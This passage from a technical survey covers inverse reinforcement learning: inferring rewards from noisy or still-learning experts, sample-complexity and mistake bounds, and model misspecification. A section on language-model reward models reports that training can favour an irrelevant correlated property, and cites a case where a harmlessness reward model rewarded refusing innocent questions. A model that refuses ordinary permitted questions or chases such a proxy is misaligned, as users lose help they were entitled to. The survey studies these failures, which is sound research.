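The total stays bounded because a wrong answer about a nearly correct guess does little damage. Let E be the expected total error. On average, the noisy answers still point in the right direction, with a strength of at least κ times the error. The damage from wrong answers counts towards the regret bound in the same way as the expert's shortfall did, and it is at most E. Together, these facts give, up to a constant factor,

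$$\kappa E\le\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt E,$$

and solving for E gives the bound. If one answer in ten is wrong, κ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.6 times as high as with perfect answers. If four in ten are wrong, κ is 0.2 and the bound is 25 times as high.

An earlier bound by Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider grew as the 25th power of d. Sakaue's result answers their question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm could keep the total error polynomial in d and independent of the number of guesses. The result doesn't cover an expert whose errors all favour the same wrong reward. For example, an expert that always overlooks the same danger gives consistently wrong answers where that danger is present, and κ would have to be negative.

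### Estimating the environment as well

All these methods assume that the learner knows which behaviours each task allows. In a decision process, this requires knowing the transition probabilities. If the learner must estimate them from samples, the number it needs depends on what counts as success.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask only for a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal in the true environment. The learner knows the policy and estimates the transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, they show that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough if some reward favours the expert's actions by a fixed margin. Their later paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proves that any method needs at least on the order of n log n samples.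 Meeting this criterion doesn't identify the reward, since both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.99) would meet it in the café task.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for the whole set of rewards that explain the expert's policy. The learner succeeds if every reward in the true set lies within ε of one in the estimated set, and the other way round. It can request a sample of the next state and of the expert's action in any situation it likes. For tasks that last H steps, the number of samples it needs is of order

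$$\frac{H^3nk}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(n+\ln\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This is both a lower bound and, up to logarithmic factors, an upper bound. The second n appears because the estimate has to be accurate for every possible reward at once. The learner therefore has to estimate the chance of reaching each next state, whereas for a single known reward it would need only an average value. Even then, it has only measured the ambiguity that one environment leaves, not resolved it.

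In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show that this goal is unattainable when there are very many states, even if the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their learner instead estimates, for any proposed reward, how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under that reward. It succeeds if all these estimates are accurate to within ε. In linear environments, the number of samples their algorithm needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In ordinary finite environments, its sample requirement matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

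This test measures how well a reward explains the expert in one environment. It can't identify the expert's own reward, because the zero reward makes every policy optimal and so always has a shortfall of zero.

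## Inferring the reward from an expert who is still learning

In the last section, the expert's errors only made inference harder. When the expert is still learning, its errors can help, because it stops making large errors sooner than small ones. A newcomer to a town soon gives up on a terrible café but keeps returning to one that is nearly as good as the best. A perfect expert would go to the best café every day, so we could not tell how much worse the others are.

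Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) call this the inverse bandit problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. A demonstrator repeatedly chooses among the same K actions. Each action gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean that the demonstrator doesn't know. An observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and estimates each action's gap, the difference between the best action's mean and its own. In this section, regret is the demonstrator's total loss from not always choosing the best action, and T is the number of choices it makes.

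### Timing the last try

One common method for the demonstrator is successive elimination. It tries all remaining actions in turn. Once it has tried each of them n times, it drops any action whose average reward is at least 2C(n) below the best average, where

$$C(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

The observer estimates an action's gap as 2C(n), where n is the number of times the demonstrator tried the action before dropping it. One try earlier, the difference between the two averages was still below the threshold. A single reward changes an average only slightly, so the difference must have been almost equal to the threshold when the demonstrator dropped the action.

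Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the demonstrator makes 10,000 choices. If it drops the worse action after 295 tries, the observer estimates a gap of 0.50 between the two probabilities. If it drops that action after 1,179 tries, the estimate is 0.25. In the first case, the observer knows the difference between the demonstrator's two averages to within 0.003. But those averages come from only 295 tries each, so their difference has a standard error of about 0.036. Nearly all of the observer's error therefore comes from the demonstrator's sampling error.

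The other method Guo and colleagues study is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which always plays the action with the highest sum of average reward and C(n), where n is counted separately for each action. UCB never drops an action for good, so the observer looks for the last time the demonstrator tried the worse action before going back to the better one. At that point the two sums were nearly equal, so the gap is about the difference between the two values of C. With 62 tries of the worse action and 9,900 of the better one, the estimate is 0.545 − 0.043, or again 0.50.

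### Better estimates require more regret

Guo and colleagues prove that no observer can do much better, whatever algorithm the demonstrator uses. If the demonstrator tries action i an expected E[n_i] times, the expected error in the action's estimated mean is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\Big)$$

in either the original problem or a nearly identical one. The second problem differs only in the mean of action i, by an amount of order 1/√E[n_i]. That many noisy rewards are too few to tell the two means apart, and the demonstrator's choices can't contain more information than the rewards behind them. The bound holds even if the observer sees the rewards too. The estimates from elimination and UCB match it up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

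Every try of a worse action adds its gap to the regret, so with two actions and a gap of Δ, the error is of order √(Δ/regret). Guo and colleagues also consider more cautious demonstrators, which replace ln T in C(n) with (T^α − 1)/α for some α between 0 and 1. For the example above, the typical figures are roughly:

| Demonstrator | Tries of the worse action | Regret | Standard error of the gap |
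|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 62 | 31 | 0.055 |
| Elimination | 295 | 147 | 0.036 |
| Elimination with α = 0.25 | 1,152 | 576 | 0.018 |

Watching an efficient demonstrator for longer reduces the error very little. In this example, ordinary elimination tries the worse action about 32 ln T times in T choices, so halving the error left after 10,000 choices would take 10¹⁶ choices. With α = 0.25, it would take about 1.9 million.

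The observer also learns least about the worst actions, because the demonstrator abandons them first. Guo and colleagues saw this in simulations with four actions. With two actions, the mean squared error fell almost in inverse proportion to the regret, as the theory predicts. They also applied the method to simulated tests of 20 battery-charging protocols, based partly on real data. From the order in which an experimenter tested the protocols alone, they could estimate how long batteries would last under each, and the estimates improved as the experiment got longer.

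### Reading a reward vector from one run

When there are thousands of actions, the demonstrator can't try each of them hundreds of times. Guha, James and colleagues, in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), return to rewards that are linear in known features, with a hidden reward vector θ*. Their demonstrator uses Phased Elimination, which works in phases ℓ = 1, 2, 3, … with a target accuracy ε_ℓ = 2^(−ℓ):

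1. It spreads its tries over the remaining actions so that its estimates of all their values are likely to be accurate to within ιε_ℓ, where ι is a constant below 1.
2. It fits a reward vector to the rewards from this phase by least squares.
3. It drops every action whose estimated value is more than 2ε_ℓ below the best.

Halving the target takes about four times as many tries, so the target in the last phase, L, is of order 1/√T when the number of features is fixed.

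An action that the demonstrator drops in phase L passed the previous phase's test but failed the one in phase L, so its true gap is between 2(1 − ι)ε_L and 4(1 + ι)ε_L. The observer assumes a gap of 2(1 + ι)ε_L for all such actions. With ι = 0.5 and six phases, the true gap is between 0.016 and 0.094, and the observer assumes 0.047.

The observer then picks d of these actions, spread out in different directions around the best one, and solves

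$$a^{\top}\hat\theta=\mu^{*}-2(1+\iota)\varepsilon_L$$

for all of them at once, where μ* is the best action's mean reward. Guha and colleagues assume that the observer knows μ* and the best action. The right-hand side is the same for every action, so the estimated vector is perpendicular to the flat surface through the d chosen points. With two features, the observer draws a line through two actions on either side of the best one and treats it as a line of equal reward.

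The two actions aren't exactly equally good, so the line is slightly tilted. The tilt is roughly the difference in their rewards divided by the distance between them. Its size therefore depends on how far apart two nearly optimal actions can be:

- If the actions fill a disc, an action at a small angle β from the best one has a gap of about β²/2. Actions with a gap of order ε are then about √ε apart, and the tilt is of order √ε, or T^(−1/4).
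- If the best action is at a sharp corner, the distance shrinks in proportion to ε and the tilt doesn't shrink at all.
- If the set is almost flat around the best action, the distance hardly shrinks, and the tilt is of order ε, or T^(−1/2).

Guha and colleagues describe this by a number ω, which is 1 for the corner, 2 for the disc and very large for the nearly flat set. They prove that the relative error is of order

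$$T^{-\frac{\omega-1}{2\omega}}$$

for a fixed number of features. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds on a disc but only about four times as many on a nearly flat set.

The theorem also requires a dense set of actions, so that the demonstrator always has suitable ones left to drop. In any finite set with a single best action, the demonstrator eventually drops all the others. Its choices then provide no new information, so the estimate stops improving.

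### A limit of √(d/T)

Guha and colleagues also prove that no observer can guarantee an error below order √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors. Their proof compares θ* with a second reward vector at distance r from it in a random direction v. The mean reward of an action a differs by r·aᵀv between the two vectors. If actions have length at most 1, (aᵀv)² averages at most 1/d over random directions. After T noisy rewards, the evidence for one vector over the other is therefore at most of order r²T/d. This is too little to tell them apart unless r is at least of order √(d/T).

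With eight features and 80,000 rounds, √(d/T) is 0.01. The limit applies even to an observer who sees the rewards. In the nearly flat case, the error bound for Guha and colleagues' estimator matches the limit's dependence on T, but it grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

### Experiments on balls and film ratings

To test the method, Guha and colleagues drew 4,000 actions from the surface of each of three shapes: the ℓ1 ball, which has sharp corners; the ℓ2 ball, which is round; and the ℓ5 ball, which resembles a cube with rounded edges. The table gives the length of the error, relative to the length of θ*, for the observer's estimate and the demonstrator's final estimate.

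| Features | ℓ1: observer | ℓ1: demonstrator | ℓ2: observer | ℓ2: demonstrator | ℓ5: observer | ℓ5: demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.499 | 0.401 | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 1.392 | 0.281 | 1.136 | 0.379 | 0.722 |

With eight features, the observer did better than the demonstrator on all three shapes, even though it saw no rewards. However, the observer had the advantage of knowing the best action and its mean reward, which the demonstrator had to find.

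With six to eight features, the error fell as T to a power between −0.41 and −0.49. This is faster than the theorem's guarantee, which is a power of −0.25 on the round ball and nothing at a sharp corner of the ℓ1 ball. One possible reason is that 4,000 points are sparse in so many dimensions, so the last actions eliminated may have been further from the best one than the theory assumes. The runs also had only three to six phases, so they are weak evidence of how the error behaves in the long run.

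In a more realistic test, a simulated recommender chose among 4,000 films for a user, and the observer inferred the user's tastes from the recommendations. Guha and colleagues built the film features and the users' reward vectors from MovieLens ratings and averaged the results over ten users. With two, four, six and eight features, the observer's relative error was 0.29, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.50, while the demonstrator's own error was 0.004, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.46. An error of 0.50 means the estimated reward vector can point up to 30 degrees away from the true one, which is enough to misrank many pairs of films with similar rewards.

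### If the observer has the wrong algorithm in mind

All these estimates rely on knowing how the demonstrator decides to drop an action. If the demonstrator in the two-action example uses confidence intervals half as wide as the observer thinks, it drops the worse action after about 74 tries, and the observer infers a gap of 1.0 instead of 0.5. More data would not correct this error. But it multiplies every gap by the same factor, so the observer can still tell that one action's gap is twice another's, as Guo and colleagues point out.

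Mistaking one algorithm for another can be worse. If the demonstrator uses UCB but the observer assumes elimination, the observer infers a gap of 1.09 from 62 tries. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by that much, so in this case the observer would at least notice the problem.

Some algorithms don't reveal the size of any gap. A demonstrator might try actions at random for the first T^(2/3) rounds (464 when T = 10,000) and then stick with whichever had the best average. Its average regret per round still tends to zero, but the number of random tries is the same whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.05.

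*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer cannot always infer the reward if it knows only that the demonstrator's average regret tends to zero. A demonstrator that always chooses the first action meets this condition both when all actions are equally good and when the others are worthless, so the observer cannot tell these cases apart. The observer can still act well by copying the demonstrator's previous choice, which keeps its total loss within 1 of the demonstrator's regret.

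The positive result is for a demonstrator that follows the same exponential formula as the entropy-regularised expert, but with its current reward estimates in place of the true values. Once these estimates have settled, the observer can infer the reward gaps between actions from how often the demonstrator chooses each one. With a gap of 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time. If its total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. But the demonstrator never stops choosing the worse action, and in this example it loses about 600 in reward over 10,000 rounds. The observer also has to know λ, because the inferred gaps are proportional to it. If it assumed λ = 0.5 instead of 0.25, it would infer a gap of 1.0 instead of 0.5.

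### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, allow the observer to be somewhat wrong about the demonstrator's algorithm, but their observer estimates the gaps the demonstrator currently believes in rather than the true gaps. If early bad luck has convinced the demonstrator that a gap is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, the observer should estimate 0.7.

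They consider demonstrators that choose at random according to their beliefs. The best known is Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each action from its current beliefs and plays the action with the highest draw. As a reference, Petriconi and colleagues use a similar rule with a simple formula. It chooses action a with probability

$$q_a=v\Big(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\Big),$$

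where μ_a is the believed mean, σ_a is the demonstrator's uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. For normally distributed rewards, σ_a depends only on the initial uncertainty, the noise and the choices so far, so an observer that knows the first two can compute it. The observer then inverts v, and κ cancels when it subtracts one mean from another.

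The inversion works well only while the demonstrator is undecided. Take two actions with σ = 0.1 and let v be the normal distribution function. If the demonstrator chooses the worse action with probability 0.16, it believes the gap between them is about 0.20, and an error of 0.009 in the probability changes the inferred gap by only 0.008. If the probability is 0.01, the believed gap is 0.47, and the same error could raise the inferred gap to 0.62. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the demonstrator does not play its most frequent choice and both actions have a probability above a threshold. These rounds become rarer as the demonstrator settles on one action.

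The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single choice provides little information about them. One solution is to have the demonstrator update its beliefs only between batches, so that the observer can estimate the probabilities from the frequencies within each batch. With four actions and 40 batches of 500 rounds, the observed frequencies are all within 0.094 of the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. These estimates are too rough to use when an action has become rare.

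If the demonstrator's choice probabilities differ slightly from the reference rule's, the error bound is proportional to the largest difference. Any difference in believed gaps adds directly to the bound. Thompson sampling produces the same beliefs as the reference rule, so only the error from choice probabilities applies to it. In simulations, inverting one version of the rule with the formula for another gave nonzero but bounded errors.

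The first part of the bound shrinks as T grows, even if the observer's estimates stop improving. The bound averages the error over all T rounds and counts unused rounds as having zero error, so it can fall simply because the observer makes fewer estimates.

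## Setting a budget of observations and checking the assumptions

Anyone using these methods has to decide in advance how many demonstrations or corrections to request from an expert. The table gives the relevant bounds for a small problem with a strict tolerance and a large problem with a loose one. In both, each coordinate of the hidden reward lies between −1 and 1.

| Setting or method | Counts | d = 10, ε = 0.01 | d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 | What the expert provides |
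|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner designs the tasks | Tasks | 7 | 4 | A demonstration in every task |
| Any learner, tasks from outside | Expected mistakes, at least | 12.5 | 500 | A verdict in every task, a demonstration after each mistake |
| Exact centroid | Mistakes, at most | 131 | 8,042 | The same |
| Ellipsoid method | Mistakes, at most | 1,571 | 14.3 million | The same |
| Revocable stretches | Mistakes, at most | 12,750 | 127,500 | A demonstration in every task, no verdicts |

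The first row counts tasks, so a learner can stop once it has completed them. The other rows count mistakes, which may be spread over any number of tasks. A learner that has made 40 mistakes in two years and none in the past six months may still make 91 more.

The centroid learner can update this allowance as it goes. The mistake bound follows from the volume of the uncertainty set K, so at any time the number of mistakes still possible is at most

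$$\frac{\ln \mathrm{vol}(K)+d\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{0.459}.$$

Suppose there are ten unknowns, ε = 0.01, and K has shrunk to a cube with sides of 0.1, so the learner knows every coordinate to within 0.05. The learner may still make 65 mistakes, half the number originally allowed.

For learners that don't randomise, the lower bounds of 12.5 and 500 rise to 60 and 3,000.

The ellipsoid method's bound on mistakes is smaller than that of revocable stretches in the small problem but far larger in the large one. Its bound grows roughly with d², and the other with d/ε. The ellipsoid method loses its advantage at 78 unknowns when ε = 0.01 and at 12 when ε = 0.1. The centroid has the smallest upper bound in both columns, but with 1,000 unknowns the sampling method would need on the order of 10¹⁸ operations per cut. Acting on the centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid avoids the sampling and has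 a bound of about 19,100 mistakes.

### When a feature is missing

All these figures depend on the expert's reward being a weighted sum of the learner's features. Suppose the expert values the café at 0.6 and a steep path at −0.9, but the learner has a feature for the café and none for steepness. When the path is flat and the task reward is −0.5, the expert goes, which implies that the café is worth at least 0.5. When the path is steep and the task reward is zero, the expert stays away, which implies that the café is worth at most 0, so no value for the café fits both choices.

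A learner that keeps every comparison finds its uncertainty set empty after these two demonstrations. A learner that cuts through the centre only after mistakes takes longer to detect the inconsistency. With one unknown and ε = 0.01, it can make at most eight mistakes if the assumptions hold, so a ninth proves that an assumption is false. A learner that updates an estimate without ruling out any values gets no such proof, and its estimate never settles because it rises after flat paths and falls after steep ones.

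But if every path to the café is steep, a value of −0.3 explains everything the expert does. The learner makes no further mistakes, so there is no reason to suspect its features until a flat path to the café is added.

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a similar problem in an environment with continuous states. The true reward there contains products of two state variables, such as s₁s₂, while the learner's features include only squares. According to the paper, discrete environments avoid this problem if every state has its own feature. With continuous states, a poor choice of features limits how accurate the inferred reward can be. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are always equal in the demonstrations, half the sum of their squares fits the product exactly. If they have opposite signs but equal magnitudes in a later environment,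 the estimate has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign.

Small omissions do less harm. Suppose some weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, gives every action's value to within ζ. After a mistake, the value of the expert's action then exceeds that of the learner's by more than ε − 2ζ under θ plus the task reward. As long as ζ is below ε/2, a cut through the centroid still keeps θ, and the mistake bound holds with ε − 2ζ in place of ε. For ten unknowns, ε = 0.01 and ζ = 0.004, the bound rises from 131 to 166. The guarantee no longer holds once ζ reaches 0.005.

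Methods that bound total loss have no such threshold. They treat an expert with an unmodelled preference as one that falls short by up to 2ζ in every task, and Sakaue's bound on the loss against the best actions grows in proportion to the total shortfall. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) finds a comparable effect for agents that infer a reward as a weighted sum of learned features. The regret bound gains a bias term if the true reward isn't exactly such a sum.

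### When the expert changes or overlooks something

The method assumes that the hidden reward is the same in every task. If the reward changes, earlier cuts may exclude the new one, and the learner then keeps making mistakes in tasks it used to handle well. It can recover by restarting whenever it exceeds its allowance, and the earlier bound for wrong demonstrations then also covers changes in the reward. With ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, the learner makes at most 1,319 mistakes if the expert's priorities change once a year for nine years. Small fluctuations don't require a restart. If every coordinate of the reward stays within 0.004 of a fixed value, no action's value moves by more than 0.004, and the bound of 166 still applies.

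When the allowance is exceeded, the learner can't tell from that alone which assumption failed, but repeating an old task can help. If the learner's model is missing a feature the expert cares about, the expert will make the same choice as before, apart from ties, because the task is the same. An expert whose reward has changed may choose differently and will then stick to the new choice. An expert who errs at random may switch back and forth.

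An expert who overlooks mistakes is harder to detect, since the learner can't tell a missed mistake from approval. If the expert misses each mistake independently with probability q, the centroid learner makes at most 131/(1 − q) mistakes on average, or 262 if the expert misses half. But if the expert always overlooks the same kind of mistake, the learner can repeat it in every task without using up its allowance. Only someone else can discover this, for example by reviewing a sample of the behaviour the expert accepted.

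### Mistakes too costly to make once

A mistake bound counts a rude manoeuvre and a fatal crash equally. Suppose the crash has a reward of −1 and the rude manoeuvre has a reward of −0.0002. For rudeness to count as a mistake, the tolerance has to be about 0.0001. This raises the centroid's bound for ten unknowns only from 131 to 231, but any of those 231 mistakes could be the crash.

The lower bound shows that no learner can start without knowledge, act on its own judgement and never make a mistake, but the choice of protocol affects whether mistakes harm anyone. In the main protocol of Amin and colleagues, the expert can examine the proposed policy before the learner acts, and a mistake then takes up only the expert's time. In their version with trajectories, the expert watches while the learner acts, so a mistake may do harm before the expert can object.

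The learner could also ask for a demonstration whenever some reward in its uncertainty set would make its planned action lose more than ε. It would then make no mistakes while the assumptions hold. However, the mistake bound doesn't limit the number of questions, because many answers will confirm the learner's plan and may remove almost nothing from the uncertainty set.

### A wrong model of how the expert chooses

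Learners also need a model of how the expert's reward leads to its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how inaccurate the inferred reward can be if this model is slightly wrong. They consider experts that are optimal, experts that choose better actions exponentially more often, and experts that maximise reward plus entropy.

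Two rewards can be compared by removing from each whatever can't affect the ranking of policies in the environment, scaling what is left to length 1, and taking half the distance between the results. A value of 0 means the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs from the expert's by any amount, it can't guarantee a value below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

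These results rely on rewards for moves between states. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any potential, doesn't change the behaviour of an expert with discount factor γ. But for an expert whose discount factor differs from γ by 0.001, a term of size 0.001Φ(s′) remains. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, this term is as large as a reward of 1.

The hidden rewards of Amin and colleagues depend only on the state, so they can't contain such a potential unless it is constant. Skalse and Abate mention that restricting the rewards might avoid their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. A wrong discount factor can still mislead the learner, but in simple cases the harm grows with the size of the error. Suppose an expert is indifferent between receiving a small reward at every step from now on and receiving a larger one at every step starting 20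 steps later. If the expert's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.901, the learner misjudges the ratio of the two rewards by about 2 per cent. If it assumes 0.95, it is off by a factor of nearly three.

A learner that designs its tasks can avoid the problem. In the binary search, the expert chooses between a constant reward and nothing, so the better choice is the same for every discount factor.

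Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which are inevitable when the learner estimates choice probabilities from samples. They show that, in any model where the policy depends continuously on the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards at a distance close to 1. For example, an expert that likes something very slightly and one that dislikes it very slightly both choose almost at random, though their preferences are opposite. The distance is large partly because the measure scales weak and strong preferences to the same length. Confusing two very weak preferences does little harm in terms of the expert's own reward. They acknowledge that their measure is demanding and that weaker guarantees may be possible with another.

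A wrong value of the randomness parameter λ changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The error matters more in the repeated problem, where the learner subtracts a task reward R whose scale is fixed. If the learner assumes a λ twice the true one, it infers twice the sum of the hidden reward θ and R, and subtracting R leaves 2θ + R instead of θ. A café worth 0.6 then appears to be worth 0.7 when R is −0.5 and 1.7 when R is 0.5. The learner can detect the error from this disagreement between tasks, but could not if the task reward never varied.

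Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. A good fit to the data doesn't show that a model is right. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a learner with the wrong model can still infer a well-defined reward, but it may not be the expert's. If every state and action can have a separate reward, the entropy model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so no amount of data from a single environment would contradict it. Skalse and Abate advise users to examine inferred rewards carefully, combine demonstrations with other kinds of data, and optimise policies in ways that account for the possibility that the reward is wrong.

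### Rewards that fit the data but train bad behaviour

The same problem arises with reward models, neural networks that learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of how acceptable an answer is and an irrelevant property that was correlated with approval in the training data.

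Suppose the two parts of the score count equally. People accept one answer 80 per cent of the time, and it lacks the irrelevant property. They accept another 40 per cent of the time, and it has the property in full. The first answer scores 0.4 and the second 0.7, so training favours the worse one. If the model gave both equally often before training and gives only the second afterwards, the share of its answers that people accept falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The paper constructs a similar case, with a reward that looks predictive on the training data.

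*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found a real case in which a reward model for harmlessness gave language models high scores for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, not used in the training, penalised the same refusals. The fault didn't show on a set of harmful prompts, because refusing was the right response to them. As with the steep path to the café, a reward for refusing looks the same as a reward for avoiding harm when every test prompt is harmful.

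Researchers commonly test reward models by measuring how often they rank the best of several answers first. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) checked how well this accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Even for measures they designed to ignore harmless errors, the correlation didn't exceed 0.4.

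Part of the reason is that the effect of a reward model's error depends on the language model being trained. Overrating an answer that the language model almost never gives hardly changes training, but giving a moderate score to a bad answer that it often gives can leave training stuck on that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that underrating a mediocre but common answer can even speed up training, because the language model then moves directly to the best answer.

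*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar discrepancy. Its two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion weights, did about equally well on a benchmark of 3,162 questions, but training with the larger one produced noticeably better language models.

A mistake bound avoids this gap between fit and behaviour because it limits how many times the learner's proposed policy can fail. A low error rate on someone else's comparisons doesn't guarantee that the policy will rarely fail.

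### From linear rewards to neural networks

The cutting-plane methods don't carry over directly to a neural reward. When the reward is linear in its weights, each demonstration rules out all weights on one side of a flat boundary. With a neural network, the boundary is curved, and the remaining weights may form several separate regions. Their centroid may then be a point that the demonstrations have already ruled out.

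Dewasurendra's vote doesn't need linearity, only a finite list of candidates that comes close to every possible reward. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the total loss is at most

$$G\left\{p\left[\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{4BRS^{L-1}\sqrt L}{G}\Big)+3\right]+2\right\}.$$

Here p is the number of weights, L is the number of layers, and G is the largest possible loss in one task. B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, R on the length of the inputs, and S on how much one layer can stretch its input.

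The bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but it grows in proportion to p. For a network with a million weights in four layers, G = R = S = 1 and B = 40, it is about 11.3 million. Since the loss on each task is at most 1, the bound is uninformative for the first 11.3 million tasks, and it guarantees an average loss of 0.01 only after 1.1 billion.

The computation is even less feasible. Kitaoka estimates that the vote for linear rewards with d unknowns takes time proportional to (12T)ᵈ in each round, where T is the number of tasks. With a thousand tasks and a million unknowns, (12T)ᵈ has about four million digits. Dewasurendra presents the result as a statement about information, not as a way to train networks. The vote would also give a designer no reward estimate to inspect.

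In practice, far fewer observations than weights can be useful. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) trained a language model with about seven billion weights on about 27,000 preference comparisons. Training on smaller shares of these comparisons made the final model less helpful. This is weak evidence about how much data is enough, because it comes from one dataset and one model, and the helpfulness scores came from another learned reward. But it does show that the number of weights is a poor guide to the number of observations needed. Such a model has already learned a great deal from text before training on the comparisons, whereas the bounds assume a learner that starts with no knowledge beyond the size of the weights.

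Which observations the learner gets can matter as much as how many. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, found that these models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks and did worse on tasks that were harder to judge. The models scored signs of progress too highly and penalised bad behaviour along the way too little. The paper argues that they need to see examples of failure in order to learn the difference. In the repeated problem, each correction automatically provides such an example by pairing the learner's own bad choice with a better one.

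The variety of environments also matters. When Villin and colleagues spent all 100 demonstrations in one of their ten environments, the largest loss in new environments was 0.182, compared with 0.032 when they rotated through the ten. They also prove that if a new environment depends on aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal, more demonstrations from the list can't reduce the resulting error.

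As a compromise for future work, Villin and colleagues suggest using a network's last hidden layer as the features and learning only the weights that combine them. With 1,000 such features and the rest of the network frozen, the second column of the budget table would apply. The features would have to reproduce the value of every action to within less than 0.05 (half the tolerance), and nobody can check this for tasks that have not yet arisen.

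### Using the figures as guidance

Amin and colleagues present their work as a contribution to AI safety. They write in their abstract that specifying an agent's goals in detail is tedious and expensive, but that a goal stated in general terms may lead to unwanted behaviour. They give the example of a working day on which someone gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues. Each task has its own goal, while concerns such as health, money, morality and the law apply to all of them. They write that the problem they address would be solved if the agent knew these shared concerns.

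For setting a budget, the bounds have an advantage over a test score because they hold for any sequence of tasks, and a designer rarely knows in advance which tasks an agent will face. Their explicit constants also make the assumptions testable. If the bound is 131 mistakes, a 132nd proves that an assumption about the features, the expert or the constancy of the reward is false. No comparable number of mistakes would force the designer of a neural reward model to conclude that the model is wrong.

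The lower bound also applies to neural networks, because any class of rewards that includes all the linear ones is at least as hard to learn in the worst case. A learner with 1,000 independent unknowns and no prior knowledge must therefore expect 500 mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1, whatever its architecture.

Few real problems match the assumptions behind these figures, which is an argument against using them as a budget. The figures can be far too high when the learner has prior knowledge. If it already knew all 1,000 coordinates to within 0.05, it would make no mistakes at that tolerance, and the minimum of 500 would not apply. They can also be far too low when a feature is missing, because the number of mistakes then has no limit. The upper bounds are therefore safest as alarm thresholds, and a designer who relies on them should set aside part of the budget for tasks unlike those the learner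 has already seen.
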